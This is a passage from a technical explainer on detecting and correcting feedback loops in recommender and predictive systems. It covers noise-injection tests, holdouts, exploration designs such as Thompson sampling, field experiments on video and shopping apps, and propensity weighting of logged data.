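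Today's and tomorrow's predictions will be similar even without feedback, because a news page is usually still a news page the next day. Switching the model off would remove its influence, but other software may depend on its output, and the operator may not know every route by which feedback occurs. Added noise avoids both problems. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the prediction ŷ(t) for each case as usual, and draw a random number ν(t) that averages zero and is independent of everything else.
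2. Publish ŷ(t) + ν(t) instead of ŷ(t), and store both numbers.
3. In the next period, compute the prediction ŷ(t+1) for the same case from its new inputs.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts ŷ(t+1) from ν(t). Its slope k estimates the feedback.

The slope is the covariance of the noise with the next prediction, divided by the variance of the noise:

k = Cov(ŷ(t+1), ν(t)) / Var(ν(t))

If k is 0.2, raising a published prediction by 0.1 raises the next one by 0.02 on average. The noise is unrelated to the page's content or to news trends, so it can affect the next prediction only through feedback.

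Wager and colleagues keep the model fixed in their analysis, so k measures feedback through the model's inputs, such as clicks. To measure how predictions affect outcomes, such as watch time, the operator can replace ŷ(t+1) with the later outcome. In Hardt's model of watch time, the slope is then β, the feedback strength.

#### Precision

The standard error of k is roughly the standard deviation of the next predictions divided by the product of √n and the standard deviation of the noise, where n is the number of cases. If the next predictions have a standard deviation of 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 100,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.063. A true slope of 0.1 would then be hard to distinguish from zero.

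Most of that variation probably comes from lasting differences between pages, which today's predictions already capture. The operator can therefore subtract μ(ŷ(t)), the average next prediction for pages with the same prediction today. If this reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.016, and a slope of 0.1 is easy to detect. Halving the noise would disturb users less, but the test would need four times as many cases.

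Feedback can also be nonlinear, for example if the engine features a page only when its prediction passes a threshold. Wager and colleagues then replace the slope with a curve f, and estimate it from

ŷ(t+1) − μ(ŷ(t)) = f(ŷ(t) + ν(t)) − f̄(ŷ(t)) + error

Here f̄ is the average of f over all the values the noise could have taken. The operator first estimates μ, then fits f by least squares. Only differences in f appear in the equation, so the method finds the shape of f but not its overall height. If every published prediction raised the next one by the same amount, the test would not detect the effect.

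#### Conditions

The method assumes that feedback adds an amount to the next prediction that depends only on the published prediction for the same case. This assumption fails if good pages respond to promotion differently from bad ones. The simple formula for the standard error also requires the cases to be independent.

The noise must also be large enough to change what the system does. In the video app, where cooking scores 30% and astronomy 20%, noise of one percentage point never brings astronomy to the top, so viewers see the same videos and the test finds no feedback, even though the app is locked in. Small noise shows how the system responds near its present predictions, but not what would happen if it made a different choice.

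#### The search-engine pilot

Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier in a search engine. Its operators were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and wanted early warning of harmful feedback loops.

Wager and colleagues ran the pilot on about 100,000 data points from historical logs, without adding noise to live search results. They used half the data to fit the classifier and added artificial feedback to the other half. The feedback came from about six rules, each of which raised an input by a random amount if it was already high and the published prediction was above a threshold. They simulated five periods, with noise just large enough to move a typical 50% prediction to 52.5% or 47.5%.

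They had written the rules themselves, so they could compare the estimated feedback with the real effect. The estimate was imperfect but had the right shape, even though the rules broke the assumption that feedback adds a fixed amount. It helped that they knew in advance where the curve was likely to jump. In six further simulations, including one with no feedback, the method again recovered the curve, but less accurately for high predictions, which were rare.

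The pilot is good evidence that the method can find a known loop in realistic data. It does not show that the search engine had a loop, or that the method would find an unknown one in live use.

#### Deciding whether to correct the feedback

Even if the test finds feedback, correcting for it may not be worthwhile, because the noise itself makes predictions worse. For linear feedback, Wager and colleagues compare two expected squared errors:

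- Ignoring the feedback costs k² × the average squared prediction.
- Correcting for it costs the variance of the estimated k × the average squared prediction, plus the variance of the noise.

Suppose the average squared prediction is 4, the noise is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.016, as before. If k is 0.1, ignoring the feedback adds 0.04 to the average squared error, while correcting for it adds 0.011. If k is 0.05, ignoring the feedback adds only 0.01, which is slightly less than the correction adds.

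### Comparing outcomes with a holdout

A holdout is a randomly chosen group for whom the operator withholds the model's output or does not act on it. Suppose the video app shows a video in a large frame if its predicted finish rate is high. The operator picks 4,000 viewers at random and shows each of them one such video, using the large frame for half of them and an ordinary frame for the other half, the holdout. If viewers finish 56% of the videos in the large frame and 50% in the ordinary frame, the large frame raises the finish rate by about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9.

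A model that predicts 56% for these videos will look accurate when checked against the app's usual records. The holdout shows that 6 of those percentage points come from the app's response to the prediction. If the app then trains the model on the higher finish rate without accounting for the frame, it completes the feedback loop.

A holdout, unlike small noise, measures the full effect of acting on a prediction. But the operator has to know everywhere the prediction is used. If another team uses the same score to decide which videos to advertise, the score may still influence the holdout viewers. Withholding an output can also do harm, particularly in medicine, where the output may be a warning about a patient.

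### Estimating feedback from three successive models

Hardt's method of estimating β from three successive versions needs no experiment, and it can combine the evidence from several videos. Let d₁ be the change in a video's prediction from the first version to the second, and d₂ the change from the second to the third. If δ is the strength of the penalty on large predictions, then

b = (sum of d₁ × d₂) / (sum of d₁²)

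β = (1 + δ) × b

Suppose δ is 0.2 and the predicted watch times, in minutes, are as follows.

| Video | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Q | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The sum of d₁ × d₂ is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, and the sum of d₁² is 9 + 1 = 10, so b is 0.5 and β is 0.6. The stable signal's contribution to a video's watch time is (1 + δ) × (version 2 − b × version 1), which is 4.8 minutes for P and 2.4 for Q. P's signal is therefore twice Q's, although the first version ranked Q higher.

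#### When the estimate fails

Outside changes can distort the result. Suppose a holiday adds 1.2 minutes to the watch time of both videos just before the third version trains. Its predictions become 7.5 and 5.5, and the estimate of β rises from 0.6 to 0.84. A steady trend can be even more misleading. If watch times rise by one minute every round for outside reasons, and there is no feedback or penalty, d₁ and d₂ are both 1 and so is the estimate. Repeating the calculation with later versions would give the same wrong answer.

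Sampling noise causes a different error. Suppose there is no feedback and the model has settled, so the three versions differ only by independent random errors. If the second version's prediction is too high, d₁ is too large and d₂ is too small by the same amount. Over many videos, this pushes the estimate towards −0.5, which looks like a loop with self-defeating predictions. If the true β is 0.9, the estimate for a settled model with no penalty tends to −0.05, which hides a strong loop. The method is therefore useful only while retraining moves predictions by much more than their sampling error.

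Retraining also carries errors from one version into the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) shows that a standard error calculated separately for each round leaves out this inherited error, so it can be too small. The paper also gives a method for estimating from data how the next model depends on the one in use.

Hardt's method can miss lock-in caused by selective labels. If astronomy scores 20% in all three versions because the app never plays it, both changes are zero and the calculation yields no estimate for astronomy.

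### Effects on who appears in the data

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test for loops that change which cases arrive, such as when a lender's approvals attract similar applicants. For some cases, the operator ignores the model and gives one group positive predictions and another group negative ones. After a set number of cases, the operator swaps the groups' predictions. If positive predictions attract similar cases, each group should grow while its predictions are positive.

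In simulations, longer periods between swaps made loops of every strength easier to detect. But the test raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without a loop. It worked well on real loan records with artificial feedback, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed on credit-card records, where only 0.17% of cases were fraud.

Detection also became harder as the deployed model handled more of the cases, especially if it quickly drove the mix of cases to a stable state. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the operator must detect the loop before this happens, which makes the test most useful soon after launch. They acknowledge that the test requires deliberately wrong predictions, which may be unethical or impractical.

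### Slow effects and effects that pass between people

A test that lasts one period can miss a slow effect. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model of changing tastes, a single recommendation barely changes a user's interest in a topic, and a large shift takes many. If the operator draws new noise every day, increases and decreases largely cancel out, so the gradual change may never appear. Keeping each user's noise fixed for several months would help, as would keeping the same people in a holdout. But a longer test leaves more time for outside changes. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' simulations, detection fell sharply when sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps.

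Effects can also pass from one person to another. If a navigation service diverts most drivers from the ring road, drivers in the holdout group also find it clear. Comparing the two groups would then miss much of the service's effect on traffic.

Shared training data can have a similar effect. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a large recommender that promoted recently published content more strongly in some countries. Engagement with this content also rose in countries without the change, especially where people's viewing overlapped with that of the treated countries. The recommender probably learned from the treated countries which new items were popular. The evidence is a correlation, and Brennan and colleagues say it isn't fully rigorous. If the training data did carry the effect across countries,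 the promotion's effect would look smaller than it was.

One solution is to train a separate model on each group's data. But models trained on less data usually perform worse, and the model for a small holdout would be affected most. Making the two groups the same size and leaving everyone else out of the comparison reduces this problem. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that completely isolating the groups is often infeasible.

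Another solution is to randomise whole clusters of similar users, such as countries. In Brennan and colleagues' model, only influence between clusters then causes bias, so if 80% of the influence stays within clusters, 80% of the bias disappears. Noise can also be added by cluster, with everyone in a country getting the same amount, but this makes the estimate less precise. With 50 countries whose average predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05, and noise of 0.1 as before, the standard error is 0.07, more than four times as large as in the test on 100,000 separate pages.

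## Choosing what to randomise and how much

A small amount of noise can reveal a feedback loop, but to escape lock-in, the operator has to add enough randomness for the system to retry options it has stopped choosing and correct its estimates of them. Each random choice may give someone a worse option, so collecting this information means losing some successes. The main designs differ in how many successes they lose and which mistakes they can uncover.

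### A fixed uniform share

The simplest design sets aside a fixed share ε of decisions for random choice. With probability 1 − ε, the system takes the highest-scoring option. Otherwise it picks uniformly at random from all K available options. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) give every option a probability of ε/K and add 1 − ε for the highest-scoring option. With 1,000 options and an ε of 1%, each option keeps at least a 0.001% chance of selection, so none is ruled out. The operator also knows each option's propensity, or probability of being selected, exactly and can use it to weight the data later.

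Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) used a version of this design to build *KuaiRand*, a public dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. They first sampled 7,583 videos, leaving out spam such as advertisements. Each time the recommender produced a list for a selected user, the system had a fixed probability of replacing one randomly chosen video in the list with a random draw from the 7,583. That probability is a commercial secret. Users did not know about the experiment.

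Replacing one video at a time keeps the problem manageable. There are about 10³⁰ ways to fill a page with ten videos from a catalogue of 1,000, so no operator could test whole pages at random. Jiang and colleagues note more generally that uniform random actions become inefficient as the number of possibilities grows.

#### How long it takes and what it costs

To estimate a success rate p to within a margin h, with 95% confidence, the operator needs

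n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

random observations. For a 5% rate and a margin of half a percentage point, n is about 7,300. An operator with 1,000 options therefore needs 7.3 million. If the system makes 10 million decisions a day and randomises 1% of them, it collects 100,000 observations a day and finishes in about 73 days.

Suppose the best option succeeds 6% of the time and a random one 3%. A system that always chose the best option would have 600,000 successes a day. Choosing at random in 100,000 of its daily decisions would lose 3,000 of these successes a day, or 0.5%, and 219,000 over 73 days.

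This is the loss when the system has already found the best option. If it is locked in on an option that succeeds 5% of the time, randomising loses only 2,000 successes a day, or 146,000 in total. Moving the other 99% of decisions to the 6% option then gains 99,000 successes a day, which makes up for that loss within two days of the switch.

Measuring each option separately for ten groups of users would lengthen the experiment to two years. Rare outcomes also lengthen it because they need more data. If only 0.5% of decisions lead to a purchase, estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 76,000 observations per option.

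When there are many options, one can also lead by luck. If all 1,000 succeeded exactly 5% of the time, the highest estimate would typically be about 5.8%. An operator should therefore retest the leading few options on new data before giving them most of the traffic.

The number of options often matters more than the size of the dataset, as three datasets listed by Gao and colleagues show. The last column gives the result of the formula above for a 5% success rate.

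| Dataset | Options | Random observations | Observations per option | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo news (R6A) | 271 | 45.8 million | 169,000 | ±0.1 points |
| Open Bandit | 80 | 2.7 million | 33,600 | ±0.2 points |
| KuaiRand | 7,583 | 1.2 million | 156 | ±3.4 points |

KuaiRand is therefore more useful for testing a model across many videos than for judging any one of them. Its sample also favours heavy users, because Gao and colleagues started with over 200,000 people but kept only the 27,285 who had seen at least ten random videos.

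Choosing uniformly at random from a pool can't correct mistakes about options outside that pool. The ordinary recommendations in KuaiRand cover 32 million videos, nearly all of which had no chance of being shown at random. A single random showing also gives little evidence about things people come to like slowly, such as a long serial.

### More selective designs

The uniform share gives hopeless options as many trials as promising ones. In the sizing example, the operator could stop after 1,000 trials of each option, which takes ten days, and drop every option with fewer than 45 successes. A 6% option would have about a 98% chance of surviving. If the other 999 all had a true rate of 3%, typically fewer than ten would survive. Bietti and colleagues tested a more careful version, which draws at random only from options that could still plausibly be the best, and found that it often improved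 on the basic design.

#### Randomising near the threshold

Another way to limit the harm from randomising is to randomise only close decisions. Suppose a spam filter blocks messages with a predicted spam probability above 90%. It could deliver a random half of the messages between 85% and 95% and block the rest. This does little harm because, by the filter's estimates, delivering these messages is about as good as blocking them. The operator learns how recipients treat borderline mail, and whether 90% is the right threshold.

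But randomising only near the threshold won't correct mistakes the filter makes with high confidence. If it gives a legitimate newsletter a spam probability of 99%, for example, it will block every issue without a coin toss.

#### Choosing in proportion to score

A system can also give every option a chance that rises with its score. The usual formula, called softmax, gives option i the probability

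p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / (sum of exp(s(j)/T) over all options j)

where s is the score and T, the temperature, sets how evenly the system spreads its choices. In the video app that plays only cooking, cooking scores 0.30 and astronomy 0.20. With T at 0.05, the app would play astronomy 12% of the time, which is enough to find out quickly that viewers like it.

The loss from randomising depends heavily on the temperature T and on the number of options. If one option scores 0.06 and 999 others score 0.03, even at T = 0.01 the system would choose the best option only 2% of the time. At T = 0.003 it would choose the best about 96% of the time, and each of the others about once in 23,000 decisions.

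The operator can compute every propensity and so estimate success rates for all the options, though only roughly for those with low scores, because softmax rarely picks them. This also makes the design weak against lock-in, since the more the model underrates an option, the longer the correction takes. Softmax also ignores how much evidence supports a score, so it would keep playing astronomy 12% of the time even if a million records confirmed that viewers preferred cooking.

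#### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling takes the amount of evidence into account. The system keeps a probability distribution for each option's success rate, wide when it has few records and narrow when it has many. For each decision, it does the following:

1. Draw one possible success rate at random from each option's distribution.
2. Choose the option with the highest draw.
3. Record the outcome and update that option's distribution.

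Viewers of the app finished 300 of 1,000 cooking videos and 2 of 10 astronomy videos. If the app initially treats every completion rate as equally likely, its distribution for cooking is narrow and centred on 30%, while its distribution for astronomy runs from a few per cent to about 50%. A random draw from the astronomy distribution is higher than one from the cooking distribution about 31% of the time, so the app would soon play enough astronomy to discover the mistake.

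Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, adapted the method to a Google short-video service with billions of users. Their ranking model is a neural network whose last layer describes each pairing of a user and a video with a list of 128 numbers, φ. They calculate the variance of a prediction as

v = σ² φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

where Σ adds up φφᵀ over the training records, plus a small constant. The variance is large for pairings unlike those in the records. The system replaces each predicted score with a random draw that has this variance, then ranks the videos by their draws. Inverting Σ is expensive, so Su and colleagues did it once per training run instead of after every record. They chose σ² by comparing the results with the disagreement among five separately trained models. As one would hope, the variance was higher for newer and less popular videos.

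Exploration sacrifices less performance as evidence accumulates, because the system stops testing options it has good reason to reject. The resulting estimates are precise for the best options and vague for the rest. To estimate propensities, the operator has to repeat the draws many times and count how often each option wins.

Thompson sampling fails when its distributions are too narrow. A model that treats the effects of its own outputs as independent evidence becomes too certain and stops exploring. Thompson sampling also can't help options that never reach it. Su and colleagues applied it at the ranking stage, so it had no effect on videos that the earlier retrieval stage did not nominate.

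#### Reserved slots for new items

In another experiment, Su and colleagues reserved some slots for new videos and for older ones with few positive interactions. A separate program nominated videos similar to those the user had watched, and the usual model ranked them. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it was no longer eligible for the reserved slots and had to compete for ordinary ones.

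The number of slots reserved for new videos limits how much recommendations can worsen. The operator can see how many new videos succeed after losing their reserved slots, but can estimate how an average new video would do only if the videos in those slots are chosen at random. This design misses established videos that the model has come to underrate and new videos unlike anything in users' histories.

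The table shows how often the app would play astronomy under each design. The last column gives the result if the low score is correct and viewers have finished 200 of 1,000 astronomy videos.

| Design | After 2 of 10 finished | After 200 of 1,000 finished |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform share of 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Coin toss if scores are within 5 points | Never | Never |
| Softmax with T = 0.05 | 12% | 12% |
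| Thompson sampling | 31% | Less than once in a million |
| 1% of slots for topics with under 100 plays | 1% | Never |

### The unit of randomisation

Randomising each decision separately, as in KuaiRand, gives the most information per random choice, because one person's mood that day or choices of video affect only a few observations. This works well for estimating success rates, but it can't show what happens to people who receive random outputs for months, since everyone receives only a few.

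Randomising by user can show this, but it needs more data. Suppose each selected user gets the same option 100 times, and the correlation between any two of a user's outcomes is 0.05. The required number of observations is multiplied by 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 7,300 observations per option become about 43,000, and the 73 days become more than a year.

Comparing users also hides some of the benefits of randomising, because the random data improve the shared model for everyone. Su and colleagues add that an experimental group of 1–5% is usually too small to change the training data much. They therefore train a separate model on each group's data.

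New items pose a similar problem, because if both groups of users choose from the same catalogue, a video that becomes popular through random showings in one group becomes popular in the other too. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. Each of the two groups had 5% of users and could see only its own 5% of the catalogue. The proportions have to match because if 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each video would get a twentieth of the attention it would get in a full launch, and the experiment would show almost no effect.

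Splitting the catalogue can itself reduce engagement. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a two-month test in which every group had the same recommender but a different share of creators. Groups with 10% or 2% of creators engaged less with new and little-known posts than a group with 70%. Brief views hardly changed, while completions fell the most. Engagement with established posts, which the test did not restrict, rose by about 0.5%. An operator who compares an isolated group with ordinary users could therefore mistake the effect of a smaller catalogue for the effect of randomising.

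Operators can also switch the whole system between random and normal operation from one period to the next. This suits services such as navigation, where one person's route affects other people's journeys. But switching weekly for ten weeks gives only ten observations, and a holiday in one of those weeks can distort the result.

### The schedule

If the world never changed, an operator could reduce the random share as the estimates improved, but lock-in could return if the share shrank too fast. Suppose there are two options and the random share at decision t is 1/t². The shares 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … add up to only about 1.64, however long the system runs, so each option gets an average of about 0.82 random trials in total. There is a 36% chance that the random draws never pick a given option. An option that looks bad after 100 decisions has only about a 0.5% chance of ever getting another random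 trial.

If the share of random choices at step t is 1/t, their total grows without limit, so the random draws will eventually return to every option, though in practice this may be far too late.

| Share at decision t | Random decisions in the first million | In the second million |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | 830 |
| 1/t | 14 | 0.7 |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | Practically none |

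If tastes change or new options arrive after the first million decisions, a system with a 1/t share of random choices will probably make at most one in the next million. Thompson sampling has a similar weakness unless the operator discounts old records, because its distributions keep narrowing as records accumulate. A live system therefore needs a minimum share of random choices that never shrinks. Bietti and colleagues also recommend a minimum probability for every option because estimates based on very small propensities are unreliable.

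The alternative is to randomise in bursts before each retraining. Randomising 10% of decisions for three days gives as many observations as 1% for 30 days, and all of them are recent when training starts. But three days may not be typical of the month, and users are more likely to notice odd recommendations when they make up one in ten. A mistake that arises just after a burst also lasts until the next one. For a system that retrains every ten minutes, randomising a constant share of decisions is the only practical choice.

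One theoretical argument for bursts comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which models a recommender that changes its policy only when the evidence passes a threshold. Ordinary feedback about a neglected topic may never be strong enough to pass it, but a short campaign can be. A system that adds up evidence over time would respond just as well to weak but steady feedback.

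### Better data

Recommendation platforms have tested several of these designs, and the results are clearest for the data themselves. In *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) simulated a feedback loop using a Yahoo dataset of news articles shown to readers at random. They went through the records in order and kept only those where a simulated recommender would have picked the same article. They then trained and tested new models on the remaining records.

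The recommender's influence made the new models look far better than they were. One type of model scored 0.24 for ranking accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the simulated recommender picked articles at random. The score was 0.80 when a recommender of the same type selected the data by always taking the top article. It was 0.58 when that recommender chose articles by softmax instead, and the data then covered a wider range of articles.

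Jadidinejad and colleagues read the lower scores as a loss of performance and suggest trying Thompson sampling. But the scores moved towards the result for the random recommender, so they may instead have fallen because the test became more accurate. The effect was much smaller for the other recommenders they tested. For one, the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.80, and the error margins overlap.

Su and colleagues measured how the reserved slots described above affected a live catalogue by counting how many videos attracted a given number of positive interactions after leaving the programme. The group with reserved slots had 119% more videos that reached 100 interactions within a week, and 58% more that reached 1,000. Over three months, it had about 50% more videos at every level from 10,000 to 10 million interactions. The gains therefore included very popular videos as well as modest successes.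 In a separate test, Thompson sampling raised the two one-week counts by only 5.3% and 5.7%.

These counts show that the ordinary recommender had been missing videos that people would watch, but not that people were better off, because the newly discovered videos may have taken time away from other good ones.

### Better outcomes for users

To test how catalogue size affects user satisfaction, Su and colleagues randomly removed part of the catalogue for 5% of users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further as they removed more and as time passed. They infer that enlarging the catalogue through exploration would have the opposite effect. This is plausible, but losing familiar videos may hurt more than gaining unfamiliar ones helps, and they acknowledge that the benefit could level off. They also measured satisfaction using predicted survey responses rather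 than actual ones.

Su and colleagues' experiment with separate training data is more direct. For one group of users, the recommender used Thompson sampling, based on the disagreement among five copies of the ranking model. For another group, it always chose the highest-scoring items. They trained a model on each group's records, then used both models in the same recommender, without any exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploratory data, and the gap widened over three months. Since the recommender was otherwise identical, the improvement must have come from the data. The comparison does not count any loss to the users who supplied the exploratory data.

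Thompson sampling may also benefit the users who receive it. In a six-week test on 0.3% of traffic, Su and colleagues found that the number of satisfied users rose steadily and the number of topics each user responded to positively rose by 1.25%. Exploration in such systems can have little effect on overall engagement. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a recommender that used part of its traffic purely to explore a set of about ten million new videos. It gave 6% of users a tenth of these videos to explore, and overall engagement fell by 0.05%.

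#### The Taobao experiment

Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, found no benefit from random choices in the video feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. They added randomly chosen videos from categories a user had not seen in the last 15 days. Users discovered 0.12% more new categories and total views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant.

They had more success with videos that the ranking model had scored highly but not shown for lack of space. They saved these for 30 days and offered them again if the category was new to the user. Discovered categories rose by 3.5% and completed views by 2.6%, both statistically significant.

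Fan and colleagues attribute the failure of random choices to the model overrating unfamiliar categories. It predicted 15% more clicks than occurred for these, compared with 4% more for familiar ones. However, they could calculate this only for videos that users had seen, so the figures exclude any video the model underrated so badly that nobody saw it.

For the same reason, their alternative does not address lock-in. It recovers videos with high scores, whereas a system in lock-in has given a good option a low score. The random videos in their test also seem to have been added to the candidate pool before ranking, so the model could still rank them too low to appear. The tests compared users over weeks and did not measure whether the random data improved later models. The results are good evidence that adding random candidates is a poor way to please users in the short term, but they provide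 little evidence about whether it can correct a model.

#### The sleep-reminder campaign

In spring 2022, a large Chinese video platform ran a campaign against late-night viewing, with short videos in which 28 celebrities told people to go to bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the recommender raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

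About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign, the treated users spent 2.2% more time on the app overall and 14.7% more late at night. Their total use remained 0.8–1.0% higher for six more weeks, and their late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration". They say the recommender had been showing too little celebrity content, and that responses to the reminders corrected its estimate of what people liked. The mix of recommended videos changed for weeks afterwards, but the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%, while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%. People who stay up later may also watch different things. The experiment shows convincingly that a small change can have lasting effects, but it gives only indirect evidence that the recommender escaped from lock-in.

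It also shows why higher engagement does not necessarily benefit users. If Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign gave the platform better data and more accurate recommendations, and people slept less as a result.

### The case against deliberate randomisation

Random choices are unnecessary if users are varied enough to make the system try everything anyway. Suppose the app predicts that astronomy videos have a finish rate of 20 + 20x per cent, where x is a viewer's interest in science on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 as average. Cooking's finish rate is 30% for everyone, so the app plays astronomy only to viewers with x above 0.5. If the true rate for astronomy is 50 + 20x per cent, these viewers finish more than 60% of the videos. The next version then raises its estimate for everyone, which corrects the mistake without any randomising.

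Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that always choosing the option that currently looks best, with no randomisation, works for two options under certain conditions. The main condition is covariate diversity. If X is the list of a user's features, then for any list of weights u, the users with X·u ≥ 0 must vary in every direction that the features can. This means that however the model divides users between the two options, each option must get a varied enough group for the model to learn its true value. The total loss then grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, which is the best rate any method can achieve.

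The condition can fail if the model includes a constant for each option's general popularity, because a low enough constant can put astronomy behind cooking for every viewer. Astronomy then has no viewers, let alone varied ones. In the example, this happens if nobody has an x above 0.5. With three or more options, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability.

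Other results also rely on differences between users. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes an economic model in which people who choose only for their own benefit explore enough for everyone, but only under strong assumptions about how much people differ.

The most extensive experimental support comes from Bietti and colleagues, who compared methods on more than 500 datasets. They took ordinary classification problems, treated each possible label as an option, and told the program only whether its chosen label was right. A method that favours uncertain options did best overall, and greedy choice was a "surprisingly close second". Methods designed to be safe in the worst case often explored too much and did poorly on easy problems.

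However, greedy choice did much worse on some datasets than a method that explored deliberately. The tests also assumed that cases arrive independently from a world that doesn't change, and that choices have no effect on later cases. Neither assumption holds for a recommender that shapes its users' tastes or its own catalogue.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* shows that, when there is a finite set of possible theories about the options, greedy choice succeeds if and only if every inferior option can be recognised as inferior from its own success rate alone. For example, if the operator knows that the rates of two options add up to 110%, and the system finds that one succeeds 50% of the time, then the other must succeed 60% of the time and is better. Without such knowledge, the other option could be worse, so the first can act as a decoy.

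When this condition holds, almost any sensible method succeeds, so greedy choice works only on problems that were already easy. The condition does not hold for most of the standard problems that the paper examines. When users differ, greedy choice can still succeed if rewards depend linearly on their features and the users are sufficiently diverse. If the model assumes only that similar users and options have similar results, then in almost every case greedy choice has some chance of getting stuck permanently, though that chance may be very small.

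An operator may not know in advance whether users are varied enough for greedy choice to be safe. Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First for this case. It starts without random choices and regularly tests whether each option is getting varied enough data for its estimates to improve at the expected rate. If the test fails, it switches to a method that explores. The operator can also use a failed test to decide whether an option is worth trying on random users or should be dropped. In simulations, Greedy-First did better than standard exploring methods even when users were not varied enough for greedy choice to be safe.

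Greedy-First still relies on the model having the right form, and without random choices there is little data to check that form. Bietti and colleagues warn that logs from a purely greedy system are unsuitable for testing alternatives later. An operator who expects variation among users to provide the exploration can still make a small share of choices uniformly at random to check whether it does.

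## Recording probabilities and weighting the data

Randomising produces evidence about outputs the system had stopped choosing, but most of the log still consists of outputs it was already likely to choose. If the operator trains on the whole log and counts every record equally, much of this skew remains. To remove it, the operator has to record each output's probability of being chosen (its propensity) and give more weight to records of unlikely outputs.

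### The urn with random visits

In the urn model of policing, area A has a crime rate of 10% and area B 11%, so A should receive 0.10/0.21, or 47.6%, of the patrols. Without random visits, almost all patrols eventually go to B. Suppose the force picks the area by tossing a coin on a share ε of days. The figures below extend the model of Ensign and colleagues, who did not study this case.

Let x be A's share of the balls. The probability that the officer visits A is

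q = (1 − ε)x + ε/2

Each day the force adds an average of 0.10q balls for A and 0.11(1 − q) for B. The mix settles when new balls arrive in the same proportion as those already in the urn:

0.10·q·(1 − x) = 0.11·(1 − q)·x

| Random share of visits (ε) | A's long-run share of the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

Random visits keep A in the record, but the record is correct only if every visit is random. When half the visits are random, A happens to get the right share of patrols because the random visits pull the split towards one half, but the record still understates A's crime. The urn also approaches these values slowly. With 10% random visits, it has to grow about 190-fold to halve the remaining error.

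### Weighting by propensity

The force can correct the record by adding 1/q balls for each crime the officer finds in A and 1/(1 − q) for each crime in B. The average daily addition for A is then

q × 0.10 × 1/q = 0.10

and for B it is 0.11. The visiting probability cancels out, so A's share tends to 47.6% whatever the size of ε. The influence of the starting record also fades faster, halving each time the total weight doubles. Random visits are still useful because they keep each area's propensity at ε/2 or above. With ε at 1%, no crime can count for more than 200 balls.

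The same idea lets an operator use an old system's log to estimate how well a new model would do. For each of the n outputs in the log, let r be the outcome, p the propensity and π the probability that the new model would have chosen the same output. The estimate is

V = (1/n) × sum of (π/p) × r

Researchers call this inverse propensity scoring. Its estimates are correct on average if the recorded probabilities are right and the old system had some chance of choosing everything the new model would choose.

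In the urn example, dividing crimes by visits would give the same result, but simple averages fail when the system treats different people differently. Suppose half the video app's viewers are science fans, who finish 70% of astronomy videos, and the other half finish 30%, so the true average is 50%. The app plays astronomy to 900 of 1,000 fans and 100 of 1,000 others. They finish 630 + 30 = 660 of these 1,000 videos, so the simple average is 66%. Weighting divides each group's finishes by its probability of being shown astronomy, which gives 630/0.9 + 30/0.1 = 1,000 finishes among 2,000 viewers, or 50%.

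Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, tested weighting on a search engine's spelling corrector. For a week, they randomised which alternative spellings the engine searched for, and collected about 15 million records. They used these records to estimate the results of a different version, which was serving other users that week. The weighted estimates of daily click rates matched the live results within statistical error. On the main measure of search quality, an unweighted average of the matching records was much further from the live results.

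A model can avoid this bias without weights by accounting for users' features, but only if it includes every feature that influenced both the earlier choices and the outcomes. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, simulated a team that used an extra feature for one day and then trained the next model without it. The click rate fell, even though the log included random choices. It recovered a day later, because the newest log came from a system that no longer used the feature. When two versions in an A/B test trained on a shared log, the version without the feature performed worse for as long as the test ran. Giving each version its own log solved the problem but left each with less data. Weighting also avoids the problem, because the recorded propensity already reflects every feature the system used.

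### Discarding records instead of weighting them

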